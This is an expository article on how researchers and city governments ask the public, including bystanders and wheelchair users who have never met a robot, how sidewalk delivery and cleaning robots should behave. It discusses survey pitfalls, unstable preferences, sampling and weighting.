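# Asking the public how robots should behave in shared spaces: methods for people who have never met a robot

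## What the public is asked about robots in shared spaces

Robots now carry meals along sidewalks, scrub the floors of stations, guide visitors through shopping malls and patrol car parks. Most people who come near them ordered nothing, do not own the robot and cannot change its settings. Researchers in human-robot interaction (the study of how people and robots deal with each other), city governments and robot companies have tried to find out what these people want with methods such as surveys, design workshops, citizens' panels and trials on real streets. These methods come from product design, opinion research and democratic theory, and were not all designed to answer the same question.

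### One encounter and the decisions in it

Roughly knee-high delivery robots share the sidewalks of one central business district in Seoul with about 650,000 commuters and visitors each day. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week walking alongside robots in this district and another week in a quieter one. In both places, when a robot met a pedestrian, such as an office worker walking fast with eyes ahead and a phone at the ear, the pedestrian usually gave way, sometimes at the last moment. The robot rarely moved aside. It sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice saying the words that became the paper's title.

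The meeting lasts a few seconds and involves at least five decisions: who yields, how close the robot may come, how fast it may go, what signal it gives, and whether it belongs on the sidewalk at all. Somebody has settled each of these before the office worker arrives. The operating company chose a robot that signals people to make room instead of yielding to them. South Korea's transport ministry allowed such robots on the street by exempting them from road traffic regulations for two years, and they have run in Seoul and other cities since July 2023.

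These decisions also depend on one another. A robot that always stops for people hardly needs a horn, but in a dense crowd it may never reach its destination. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that a robot's abrupt halt can startle passers-by into dodging it.

Whether the robot belongs on the sidewalk is a question about permission. The other four are about conduct, or how the robot should act once it is there. A person's answer to one kind of question doesn't settle the other. Someone may want every robot off the sidewalk and still prefer that any robots there use a voice rather than a horn. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) asked 345 people in Germany and Japan whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city. The average answers were 5.74 and 5.44 on a scale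 of 1 to 7. These averages suggest fairly high acceptance, but an engineer can't use them to decide how much room the robot should leave a pedestrian.

Whether people accept a robot can depend on where it is. A US survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov, which Semafor reported in *Americans worry robots will take jobs but not theirs, survey shows*, found most people comfortable with robots in a grocery's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% comfortable with them at the self-checkout. The type of robot and the time of day can matter too. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 25 people pairs of images of the same Seoul street and asked which looked safer. When the choice was between an empty street and one with a delivery robot, respondents picked the robot image in 51% of daytime trials and 68% of night-time trials. For a humanoid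 (a two-legged, person-shaped robot), the shares were 19% and 37%. These percentages are rough because the study had only 25 volunteers, but together with the US survey they suggest that questions about whether robots should be allowed need to specify the robot, the place and the time.

Jang and colleagues asked respondents to judge, which means to rate, rank or choose among options that someone else proposes. Nominating means proposing a behaviour oneself. Judging is quick and the answers are easy to count, but respondents can only respond to options the researcher thought of. In Jang and colleagues' study, a person who wanted better street lighting at midnight instead of a robot had no image to choose. Carreno-Medrano, Tian and colleagues (2021) observe in *Aligning Robot's Behaviours and Users' Perceptions Through Participatory Prototyping* that the general population rarely gets the chance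 to nominate what a robot should do in public.

Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state or show what they want a robot to do. People's behavior does not always show what they want. The pedestrians in Seoul repeatedly stepped aside, but this does not mean they wanted to, since the alternative was a collision.

### Bystanders are not users

A shared space is a place open to people who did not choose to deal with the robot, such as a sidewalk, station, park or shopping mall. A bystander is a person who meets a robot there without being its user, customer or operator. Researchers also call bystanders "incidentally copresent persons". Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves write in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design* that robot designers usually overlook them.

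The omission of bystanders has practical causes. A company has its users' addresses, can track what they order, and loses money when they leave. Bystanders meet the robot briefly, without instructions, and often don't know who runs it. They have no account to close, so the company doesn't lose a sale when an encounter goes badly for them.

The usual theory of why people take up a technology does not fit them well either. The Technology Acceptance Model, a standard tool since the 1980s, explains use by two beliefs, that the product is useful and that it is easy to use. A pedestrian does not intend to use the delivery robot, so neither belief bears directly on what the pedestrian will put up with. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured "existence acceptance", a concept from earlier work by Abrams and colleagues that means a person's passive approval of a robot's presence in a space they share.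 This is in effect a permission question answered on a rating scale.

Some bystanders meet the robots every working day. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a companion study of the same two districts, Cheon and Shin interviewed delivery riders, sanitation workers, building managers, parcel couriers, people handing out leaflets and local residents. They call these people "involuntary contributors" to the robots' operation. A commuter who sees a robot once and a street cleaner who works around it all week are both bystanders, but they may want quite different things from it.

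### The robots now in public places, and who has met them

A draft international standard, ISO 4448, describes a public mobile robot as a wheeled or legged ground device designed to travel along shared pedestrian pathways without visible human help. This description excludes drones and self-driving cars, although studies of self-driving cars often provide the best evidence on a given method of asking the public.

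In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped worldwide in 2025. Nearly half (117,500) were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots, mostly for guidance, public information and telepresence, came second, and cleaning robots came third. About 7,000 were full-size humanoids, many of which still depended on a remote human operator.

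These totals overstate what the public meets. In its release on the previous year's sales, *Service robots see global growth boom*, the federation named indoor transport away from public traffic as the most important transport application, which means mostly warehouses and factories. In the same release, it reported more than 42,000 hospitality robots and more than 25,000 cleaning robots. Its figure for search, rescue and security robots together was 3,100. All the counts come from a sample of suppliers that changes each year, and the federation warns against comparing one year with another. The counts do indicate orders of magnitude, with tens of thousands of new machines a year of the kinds that guide and clean, and far fewer that patrol.

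Sidewalk delivery robots, the small wheeled carriers in the Seoul example, are the type that most often surprises people outdoors. Thousands are deployed across US cities and college campuses, according to Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026), but nobody outside the companies seems to have an exact count. When the operator Avride expanded its fleet in Arlington, Virginia, it declined to disclose how many robots it had there, according to ARLnow's *Delivery robots' presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026). Starship, which runs robots on many campuses, reports almost 7 million orders on US campuses since 2019 (Robotics 24/7, *Starship Technologies survey reports robots have 97% approval rating*).

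It is harder to say how many people have met a robot. In 2018 the inspector general of the US Postal Service reported, in *Public Perception of Delivery Robots in the United States*, that a large majority of Americans expected delivery robots to be in use within five years. The robots did come into use, but only 1 in 11 Americans had seen one operating in 2025, according to a poll that the radio station Alice 96.5 described in *National Delivery Driver Week* (2025). The station did not name the pollster, and fleets have grown since, so the figure is weak and probably out of date. In the same poll, 40% thought delivery robots were a good thing, 35% opposed them and 25% had no opinion. Three quarters of the sample therefore took a side, and at least roughly two thirds of the sample did so without ever having seen a delivery robot. Many such answers are probably constructed preferences, formed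 while answering instead of recalled from memory.

Other surveys vary a good deal, partly because they count different things:

- Zeng and colleagues asked about use, on a scale from 1 (never used a robot) to 6 (almost daily). The averages were 2.34 in Germany and 1.93 in Japan.
- Of 35 people, nearly all of them staff or students, who tried a social robot at a Norwegian university for *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (2025), 62.9% had never interacted with one before.
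- In Dubai, by contrast, 58.2% of the 1,001 respondents in *Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector* (2025) had occasionally interacted with robots. More than half of that sample also reported a high interest in science and technology.

None of these questions quite measures a bystander's experience. A commuter who steps around a cleaning robot every morning but has never used one would score 1 on the German and Japanese scale.

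### Why ask at all

People who want the public consulted about robots give three reasons: the robot will be better designed, the public will be more willing to accept it, and those affected have a right to a say. Project descriptions mix these reasons together, but they should be kept separate because each requires a different method and a different definition of success.

When the purpose is to improve a robot's design, organisers can learn from people who know the place things that engineers do not know, such as when the school run starts and where the bins stand on collection day. Pelikan and colleagues describe self-driving shuttle buses that kept blocking the road near a school in the morning. Parents dropping off children honked at them, and the operators moved the start of service to after the rush. Asking beforehand might have been easier. Organisers need questions about how the robot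 should behave, participants who can raise problems themselves, and time to go into detail, so small workshops and close observation suit this purpose. They do not need a representative sample, because if one wheelchair user finds that a waiting robot blocks the curb ramp, that is a fault even if the other ninety-nine participants see no problem. Organisers can test the revised robot by running it on the street and counting near-collisions and blocked paths.

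Acceptance is measured by how many people approve, so it needs a representative sample, usually a survey with permission questions, repeated before and after the robots arrive. Success means a higher approval rating, or less of the bullying and vandalism sometimes directed at robots in public. But approval can rise without any change in the robot. Zeng and colleagues estimated that trust and social norms (roughly, the sense that other people approve) had the largest positive effects on existence acceptance in both countries, and a company can influence both through advertising. Approval might rise even if the company does nothing, since Semafor's report suggests that sentiment will probably improve simply as robots become more common. Starship's 97% approval rating comes from the company's own campus survey, in which 54% of respondents also said the robots helped them study more effectively.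 That benefit goes to people who order food, and is little evidence of how the robot affects those who have to walk around it.

The argument that people have a right to a say starts from who carries the burden. Cheon and Shin use the term "robot privilege" for the routine in which people yield to robots, and they ask who gets to define what the robots' work means for society. They do not argue for a right to take part in the decision, but their findings lead easily to one. If a private service runs on public ground and depends on daily accommodation by people who gain nothing from it, those people have a fair claim to help decide its terms. A survey of attitudes does not meet that claim. Whether to allow the robots at all must still be undecided, the people affected must be among those who speak, and they must be able to refuse. This suggests public hearings and deliberative panels with some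 power over the final decision. Such a process succeeds if participants had a fair hearing and their answer could have changed the outcome, so a panel that rejects the robots may still have fully succeeded. Chicago residents who petitioned against a sidewalk-robot pilot were making this kind of claim, and a friendlier robot would not obviously have satisfied it.

The Seoul robot could do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Suppose its makers drop the horn and keep the voice because workshop participants preferred it, and a survey then finds that the public is fond of the robot. This is plausible, because Cheon and Shin report that casual observers thought the robots "cute" and people who lived or worked alongside them thought them "admirable". The design would have improved and acceptance would be high, but the office worker would still step aside every time and would have had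 no part in deciding that people should give way to the robot.

The reasons may support each other, since people who feel heard may well accept the result. But an organiser who counts on that acceptance has a motive to stop listening when people say no.

### The main methods

The stimulus is everything participants see before they answer, whether a text, a picture, a video, a simulation or a real robot. The methods differ in stimulus as much as in size.

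| Method | What participants do | How many take part | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Judge: rate statements after reading a text or seeing a picture | Hundreds to thousands; 345 for Zeng and colleagues | Approval rates and averages, by group |
| Paired comparison | Judge: choose one of two images or behaviours, many times over | Dozens to thousands; 25 for Jang and colleagues | A ranking of the options |
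| Robot demonstration | Judge: meet a working robot, then fill in a questionnaire | Dozens; 35 in *From Framework to Reliable Practice* | Reactions to a real machine |
| Participatory prototyping | Nominate: build a robot behaviour in a workshop, watch it run, revise it | About a dozen; 12 for Carreno-Medrano and colleagues | Worked-out behaviours, with reasons |
| Mini-public | Both: a small group of citizens, ideally drawn by lot, learns about the issue, discusses it and reaches a considered judgement | From about a dozen to more than a hundred | Recommendations, with reasons and dissent |
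| Street pilot or fieldwork | Mostly neither: go about their day near a robot, which a hidden person may be steering (a Wizard of Oz study); some give short interviews | Everyone who passes; Cheon and Shin held over 30 street interviews in 120 hours of fieldwork | A record of what people do, and some of what they think |

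## Why answers from people who have never met a robot are hard to interpret

People readily answer questions about robots they have never met, as most respondents did in the American poll on delivery robots. Some may have had no view and answered out of politeness. Others may have formed a view on the spot, and might have given a different one in response to a different question. Others may hold a firm view about a kind of robot that exists only in films. All of them tick the same boxes, so an organiser can't tell them apart from a single set of answers.

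### Answers with no opinion behind them

Political scientists met this problem long before surveys about robots existed. Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same American voters the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 were on the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

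People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because there had been less time for change. Converse argued that this pattern fits a population made up of a "hard core" whose opinions never change and a remainder who answer at random each time. This "black and white" model matched the data almost perfectly on one question, whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, and less closely on the others.

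The model gives a rough estimate of how many people had a real opinion. If a share *s* of respondents never change their answer and everyone else tosses a coin each time, the share on the same side both times is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3. So if the model is right, only about 30% of respondents had a real opinion on a typical question. On housing and power, Converse put the figure below 20%.

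Researchers call the remaining answers non-attitudes. They have also looked for non-attitudes more directly, by asking about laws that nobody could have an opinion on. Smith (1981) reviewed these surveys in *Nonattitudes*. In one, 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took sides on a law that did not exist. In another, between 26% and 31% of a national sample gave opinions on two real but extremely obscure bills.

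These answers were often not random. One of the obscure bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have guessed from its name that it would curb inflation, and they supported it because they wanted inflation curbed. Their answers expressed a real attitude to inflation rather than to the bill. In the same way, a person who has never heard of sidewalk delivery robots may answer a question about them by thinking about jobs, technology companies or new gadgets in general. Such an answer will look like a considered opinion about the robot, because it will agree with the person's other answers and will probably be the same next month.

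Offering a "don't know" option removes some of these answers. Smith reports that "don't know" responses typically rise by 20 to 25 percentage points when the questionnaire offers the option explicitly. On one question in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large US survey, they rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. But some people who pick "don't know" have considered the question. In a national survey on wind energy, then an unfamiliar technology, interviewers judged that 45.2% of these respondents were torn between the alternatives. An organiser who discards all "don't know" answers about robots would lose people who have thought about the matter and see something on both sides.

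The political scientist Christopher Achen disputed Converse's reading of the data, blaming vague questions for most of the instability in people's answers. Others who reanalysed the same data also rejected a literal reading of the two-group model. Smith concluded that attitudes probably lie on a continuum, from none at all through weak and changeable to firm. This seems right, but vague wording can't be the whole explanation. Converse found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on it. Everyone was asked the same questions, so prior concern with the subject also made a difference.

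### Preferences formed while answering

A respondent with no ready opinion may still answer sincerely by constructing a preference on the spot, but that preference can depend on how the interviewer asks. Economic theories of choice assume that a person ranks two options the same way regardless of the wording used to describe them (description invariance) or the method of asking for the ranking (procedure invariance). Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the experiments that led many psychologists to give up both assumptions.

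In one of them, run on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered pairs of bets such as this one:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. When the gamblers chose between them, they split about evenly. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and they priced the second bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among the gamblers who had chosen the first bet, 87% asked more money for the second. So it isn't clear which bet these people preferred. Economists tried to eliminate such reversals with larger stakes, clearer instructions and, in one case, a design built around thirteen possible objections to the psychologists' work, but the reversals persisted.

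Slovic's explanation is that the form of the answer affects what people pay attention to. Someone who has to name a price thinks about the amounts of money, while someone who has to choose thinks more about the chances of winning. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, so that the price was in money but the prize was not, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

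Questions about robots probably have the same weakness. An organiser could ask people to choose between a robot that passes slowly at half a metre and one that passes quickly at a metre and a half, or ask how many metres of clearance each robot should leave. The second question draws attention to distance and away from speed, so it may favour a robot that the same people would have rejected in a direct choice.

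Economists eventually got rid of the reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Most people get similar practice from buying groceries or renting a home. A person who has never met a robot has had none, and even someone who passes one every day learns little about what a different robot would have been like.

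Researchers disagree about how far this problem extends. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in his 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", described a range of assumptions that researchers make about the people they question, each calling for a different method.

At one extreme, researchers assume that people have articulated values, meaning they already have a settled answer to almost any clearly worded question. The interviewer then only has to word the question neutrally and record the answer without influencing it. A large survey suits this approach. If the assumption is wrong, the survey will collect many precise answers to a question that respondents didn't understand or had never considered.

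Some researchers assume that people have only basic values, such as staying safe or being fair to others, and must work out what these imply for each new question. On this view, an interviewer who explains nothing is not neutral, because people then rely on whatever considerations happen to come to mind. The organiser has to explain the options and their consequences, present them from several angles and give people time to revise their answers. This risks introducing the organiser's own views into the answers.

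Fischhoff also described a middle position, partial perspectives, in which people have stable views on parts of a problem but have never combined them. A commuter might be sure that nothing should block a curb ramp and also sure that hot food should arrive hot, without having considered a robot that must briefly block the ramp to deliver on time. If this is right, an organiser should ask the question in several ways and treat disagreement among the answers as information.

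For many questions about how robots should behave in shared spaces, people seem to have no ready answer and must derive one from more basic values. Fischhoff (2006), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, breaks an evaluation into four steps. If the question is how close a delivery robot may pass, somebody first has to specify the robot's speed and weight and the width of the sidewalk. The respondent then has to understand the terms, including what sort of machine a "delivery robot" is, derive an answer from more general values, and express it in the form provided, perhaps as a number from 1 to 7. A short survey item allows only a few seconds for all of this.

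But giving respondents more help doesn't guarantee better answers. *Measuring Labile Values*, a review of research on poorly formulated preferences, warns that the person asking can introduce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgements. Fischhoff's group tried a more interactive procedure on two real questions, a proposed US energy tax and a river cleanup. According to the project summary in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Grantee Research Project Results*, citizens took part willingly and made sensible use of the extra analyses they were offered, but results were mixed on whether their answers changed when they should. People in such studies are known to give similar valuations to very different quantities of the same good. Similarly, a respondent might give the same answer for five robots on a street as for fifty.

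### Robots known from films and news

Respondents who have never met a robot already have impressions of robots. In *Robots in the Danger Zone*, Robb, Ahmad and colleagues (2020) say that public views of robotics and AI come largely from news reports, films, television and books, with high-profile accidents playing a large part. They draw on the "cognitive miser" theory from social psychology, which holds that people gather only the few facts they think they need and fill the gaps with mental shortcuts. They also cite a British survey of 1,078 people in which 85% said they had heard of AI, but most had a distorted understanding of it.

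The link between media and expectations is clearest for social robots, which are built to interact with people and often look somewhat human. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations*, interviewed 13 people and then surveyed 433 online. People with more experience of robots in the media expected real robots to be more skilled, and people who expected more skill also expected robots to play a larger part in society and in their own lives. People who knew of fictional robots they saw as bad were more likely to expect robots to become a threat. The survey can't prove that films cause these expectations, since people who already find robots exciting or frightening may remember more of them. Still, it suggests that media can lead some people to expect a capable helper and others a danger, neither of which has much to do with a knee-high box on wheels.

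The expectation gap is the difference between what a person thinks a robot can do and what it does. Takanori Komatsu and Seiji Yamada described a similar "adaptation gap" between the functions a user expects before an interaction and those the user perceives afterwards. They proposed that when a robot seems to do less than expected (a negative gap), people are disappointed and likely to give up on it, but when it seems to do more (a positive gap), they stay engaged. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues cite further studies that link mismatched expectations to frustration, lower trust and changes in how people intend to use a robot.

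Mistaken ideas about what robots can do can distort people's answers before they ever meet one. A person who thinks that a delivery robot can read faces may want it to work out with each pedestrian who should go first, as people do with a glance. The actual robot may detect only that something is in its way, so the answer is a sensible preference about a robot that isn't available. Contact can change such views. Ratings of trust and reliability fell after participants in Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' workshop watched a real robot carry out their designs, and *Familiarity Breeds Affinity (2025)* reports that direct experience changed employees' evaluation of a social robot.

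### What happens when people answer the same question again

The obvious way to check an answer is to ask the question again. The most thorough recent test of this kind was about allocating kidneys, not robots. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of its two studies described each patient by five features: years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours of work after the transplant, and weight. Participants judged 60 pairs in a session and could attend up to ten sessions over two weeks.

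Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers switched the patients' sides and shuffled the order of the features so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer from memory. They measured stability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they chose more often, so scores could range from 50% to 100%.

Average stability was above 99% on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial pairs. Of the 52 people who answered enough questions to be included, only 5 were perfectly stable across all six pairs. Careless clicking doesn't seem to be the reason, because participants changed fewer than 2% of their choices when a window asked them to confirm, and they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Instability was greatest where a participant's other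 choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally, so some of these people may have been indifferent.

In a second analysis, which used all the pairs, Boerstler and colleagues trained a statistical model on each participant's choices in each session and checked how often the models agreed. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. The figure was 88.6% for an artificial decision-maker that followed a fixed rule, so part of the disagreement came from the modelling.

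These were small samples of online volunteers, mostly in the United States, with nothing at stake in the decision. Choosing who gets a kidney is also more serious than choosing a robot's warning sound, and answers about robots could be more or less stable. But many robot studies also ask people to choose between two described options. The cases on which people wavered are also the ones where designers most need an answer, because they already know the answers to easy questions, such as whether robots should avoid running into people.

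### A worked example of response error

Suppose that 70% of the public truly favour a robot that stops for pedestrians over one that steers around them, and that each answer has a 0.15 chance of coming out wrong. This error rate is close to the instability in the controversial kidney cases. The share of people who say that they favour stopping is then

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64.

Suppose 70% of people truly favour a robot stopping, but 15% of respondents on each side give the opposite answer by mistake. The survey would show 64%, and a larger sample with the same error rate would not correct this. Random errors of this kind pull every result towards 50% and shrink the differences between groups. If 80% of older people and 60% of younger people truly favoured stopping, the survey would find 71% and 57%, so a difference of 20 points would look like 14.

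Now suppose that the same people answer again a week later. A person's two answers differ if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255.

About a quarter of respondents would appear to have changed their minds although nobody had. An organiser who sees 25.5% of answers change can calculate an error rate of 0.15 and use it to correct the observed 64% to the true 70%: (0.64 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.7. The correction assumes that errors are independent from one week to the next and equally likely in both directions, and that no opinions really changed. Each assumption can fail. For example, if people remember their first answer and repeat it, the estimated error rate will be too low.

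Asking people the same question twice can't detect a mistake they make both times. Suppose a robot can't tell whether a pedestrian ahead has noticed it. Out of every 100 people, 70 would want it to beep before overtaking if they knew this. But 30 of those 70 have seen films in which robots notice everything, so they assume this one will wait until it has the pedestrian's attention, and they vote against the beep. The survey finds 40% in favour, and a week later everyone gives the same answer. The answers are perfectly consistent but give the wrong majority, which random error at a rate of 0.15 could not have produced from 70% support.

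The same goes for people who answer by analogy, like the supporters of the Monetary Control Act. Repeating a question can reveal guessing and indecision, but to find a stable misconception, an organiser has to ask people what they think the robot can do, or correct the belief and see whether the answer changes.

### What people know without having met a robot

People who have never met a robot still know a great deal about the places where robots will operate. A wheelchair user knows how much room a wheelchair needs and which corners are already too tight. Nearly everyone knows what counts as pushing in, or as standing too close to a stranger. Fischhoff's 1991 article suggests that people are more likely to have settled values on matters that are familiar, that have consequences for them and that others discuss openly, and sidewalks meet these conditions far better than robots do. Converse's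 evidence also supports this, since people already concerned with a subject tended to give stable answers. A blind pedestrian who has spent years walking around abandoned scooters probably has a firm view on obstacles of any kind, including robots.

How useful an answer is depends more on what the question requires the respondent to know than on whether they have met a robot. The table gives some examples.

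| Question | What people can draw on | What they may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much width must a robot leave free? | The size of their wheelchair, stroller or shopping cart | Very little |
| When should robots stay off this street? | School hours, market days, bin collection | How many robots there will be |
| Who should give way? | Everyday rules about who makes room for whom | Whether the robot can detect a person in time |
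| Which warning sound is best? | Which noises already bother them | What the sound is like the fiftieth time |
| Would you get used to the robots? | Memories of other novelties, such as rental scooters | Nearly everything |

Answers to the first two questions are close to firsthand reports, so an organiser can use them largely as given. The last question asks people to predict their own feelings with little to base the prediction on. The question of who should give way is harder to classify, because everyday rules about making room rely on each person noticing the other. People can say what would be polite between two pedestrians, but whether the same rule applies to a robot depends on what the robot can perceive, and films mislead people about that.

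Permission questions can also require different kinds of knowledge. A person who has never seen a robot can have a well-founded opinion on whether a company should be free to use a public sidewalk for private deliveries, because that is largely a question of fairness. But saying whether the robots would make the street more dangerous means making a prediction about machines. If researchers ask only whether people would "accept" delivery robots, a "no" could be an objection on principle or a guess about accidents.

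## Choosing whom to ask

People can say the most about robots when they draw on what they know about a place, and different people know different things about the same street. Whom organisers ask therefore largely determines what they can learn. A sensible order is to list everyone the robot's behaviour affects, then decide whether participants should mirror the population or include extra members of the most affected groups, and then recruit. Organisers who recruit first tend to get whoever is easiest to reach.

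### Listing the people a robot affects

The list of people to ask about a sidewalk delivery robot starts with customers and the operator's staff. It should also include people who walk, live or work along the route, and people who depend on one feature of it, such as a curb ramp. The list can change with the time of day. In *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, Marcu, Lin and colleagues (2023) interviewed someone who thought a security robot in a park might protect children during the day but would watch homeless people sleeping there at night.

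Organisers easily overlook the people who work at a site, because the manager who signs the agreement seems to speak for them. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes trying to place a talking, multilingual robot in two British services for newcomers, one of them a university centre that answers students' questions. At the centre, the researchers met a manager and sat beside the support officers to learn what students ask. Then a new manager arrived who hadn't heard of the project. The researchers and the centre agreed to start in January 2024, but management changed again and the centre cancelled. Several months later, the researchers showed both managers and staff videos of the robot and everything it might say, and explained that it needed only a table. The centre then let them run the study.

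The other was a Scottish charity's drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers. One of the researchers had volunteered there for two years, but the staff still said no at first, because they had never seen the robot working and couldn't picture the service with it in the room. A live demonstration made them more positive, though they preferred to put it somewhere like their lounge, where visitors could choose whether to use it. The staff also helped choose the robot's task. A manager suggested enrolling refugees in English courses, but the staff were reluctant to open their database and the colleges did not cooperate. Instead, the robot explained a bike-rental scheme whose English instructions visitors found hard to follow.

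This account comes from the researchers, who wanted the staff to say yes, so it is weak evidence that the staff's doubts went away. It is better evidence that staff know things outsiders don't, such as which instructions confuse visitors. But the staff were also choosing on behalf of refugees, and an organiser who wants to know what refugees think has to ask them too.

### People with mobility disabilities

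The most detailed study of one affected group is by Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*. They first interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of them wheelchair users, for 60 to 80 minutes each by video call. Participants watched a video of a working delivery robot, looked at pictures of others, and then discussed eight design factors:

- size, comparing a small Starship robot with a FedEx robot more than twice as large in its longest dimension;
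- number, with one robot or three together;
- speed, at 2, 3.4 or 10 miles per hour;
- distance from pedestrians;
- the path a robot takes when it approaches someone;
- whether it steers around a pedestrian or stops;
- signals, including sounds, lights, icons, text and facial expressions;
- colour.

The interviewers also asked how sidewalk width, slope, crowding and weather would affect the answers.

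Participants felt they would have to compete with robots for space on the sidewalk. All 15 worried about what would happen if robots didn't make way, and ten described what they might have to do, such as backing up, taking another route or leaving the sidewalk. One said a wheelchair can easily sink into wet grass. All 15 also worried about losing access to curb ramps, and 14 reacted badly to a picture of several robots on a sidewalk. Two hesitated to pass despite the gaps between the robots, because they couldn't judge whether the gaps were wide enough or predict how the robots would move.

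The participants did not agree on a single best design. Large robots seemed more frightening and more likely to block the way, but a wheelchair user might not notice a small one in time. Three participants pointed out that a robot that stops for pedestrians might stop exactly where their wheelchair was heading, and turning a manual wheelchair takes effort and precision.

Han and colleagues then interviewed eight robot practitioners, four from companies and four from universities. Those from companies said the industry often overlooks accessibility until something goes wrong. One described a firm that always did "high impact, low effort" tasks first. If a firm measures impact by the number of people affected, work for a small group ranks last. Another said many start-ups would run out of money if they did the compliance work properly.

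In four 90-minute online workshops, a person with a mobility disability and a roboticist designed a public robot together. The pairs came up with a cargo carrier, a grocery fetcher, a guide for crossing the road and a snow plough. The roboticist in the grocery pair had assumed that the aim was speed, and admitted that a robot would be slower than a human helper. His partner, who uses a power wheelchair, wanted independence. She said she wouldn't mind if the robot took three times as long, because she disliked inconveniencing people by asking for help.

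A survey of the general population would probably have missed most of this. If one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a sample of 345, the size of Zeng and colleagues' survey in Germany and Japan, would include three or four wheelchair users, and their answers would barely change the average. If the questionnaire offered only "stops" and "steers around", respondents also couldn't have objected to where the robot stops. A question about using the robots could have been misleading too. Since 80% of Han and colleagues' participants were interested in using delivery robots, a survey might have counted them as supporters and missed their fear of being forced off the sidewalk.

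The study is limited because its participants were 32.5 years old on average and were mostly imagining encounters with robots. Han and colleagues also warn that blind people may want different things, and that the voice signals wheelchair users liked may not suit them. An organiser can't treat one group of disabled people as representing all disabled people.

### Whether to over-represent the people most affected

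Someone might object that giving extra places to affected groups is undemocratic, because a public sidewalk belongs to everyone and each person's view should count equally. The organiser also has to decide which groups are most affected, and that choice can determine the result. A panel with many wheelchair users and no housebound people who would welcome deliveries may well lean against the robots.

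An average rating can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 99 people rate a robot 6 out of 7, and one person rates it 1 because they can no longer get to the bus stop. The average is 5.95, which looks like a success. Some voting rules can hide harm to a minority in the same way.

In a survey, an organiser can largely satisfy both sides by recruiting extra members of a small group and then weighting the answers. Suppose that wheelchair users are 1% of a city, and that 90% of them object to robots waiting at curb ramps, compared with 20% of everyone else. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten wheelchair users, too few to say much about them. If the organiser recruits 300 wheelchair users and 700 other people instead, 41% of the raw answers will be objections, which overstates opposition in the city. Weighting each group by its true share gives

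0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.207.

So about 21% of people in the city object, the same result that a purely random sample would give on average. Wheelchair users have no extra influence on that figure, but the organiser can also report that 90% of them object, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points instead of 19. The citywide figure is slightly less precise, with its margin growing from about 2.5 points to 2.9.

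Researchers can't weight a workshop discussion, however, so if half the participants use wheelchairs, their concerns will probably take up much of it. That is fine when the aim is to find faults in how a robot behaves, but it is harder to justify when a panel votes on whether to allow robots at all. For that decision, a panel that mirrors the population seems fairer, as long as it hears from the most affected groups before it votes. Some things should not depend on the vote. Han and colleagues note that US regulations already require sidewalks to be accessible to people who use wheelchairs, and a majority in favour of robots doesn't change that.

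### Ways of recruiting

Each way of recruiting leaves some people out.

| Method | How it works | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Draw names or addresses by lot from a list of the population | Misses people who aren't on the list, such as those without a fixed address, and people who decline |
| Quotas | Recruit until the sample has set numbers of people by age, sex and so on | Can still be unusual in any way the quotas don't cover, such as interest in technology |
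| Online panel | Pay people who have signed up to answer surveys | Misses people who are rarely online; may include careless or automated answers |
| Open invitation | Let anyone who sees the notice take part | Attracts people with strong views and time to spare |
| Targeted groups | Approach people through a charity, workplace, club or event | Misses members of the group who have no tie to that organisation |

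Random selection is the best protection against an organiser's own preferences, but it only determines who is invited, not who attends. Turnout was low, for instance, at the citizens' panels on robots that the European research project REELER organised. Open invitations are cheap and feel democratic, but the responses can't show how common a view is. One Chicago ward's survey on sidewalk robots had this weakness because its respondents selected themselves.

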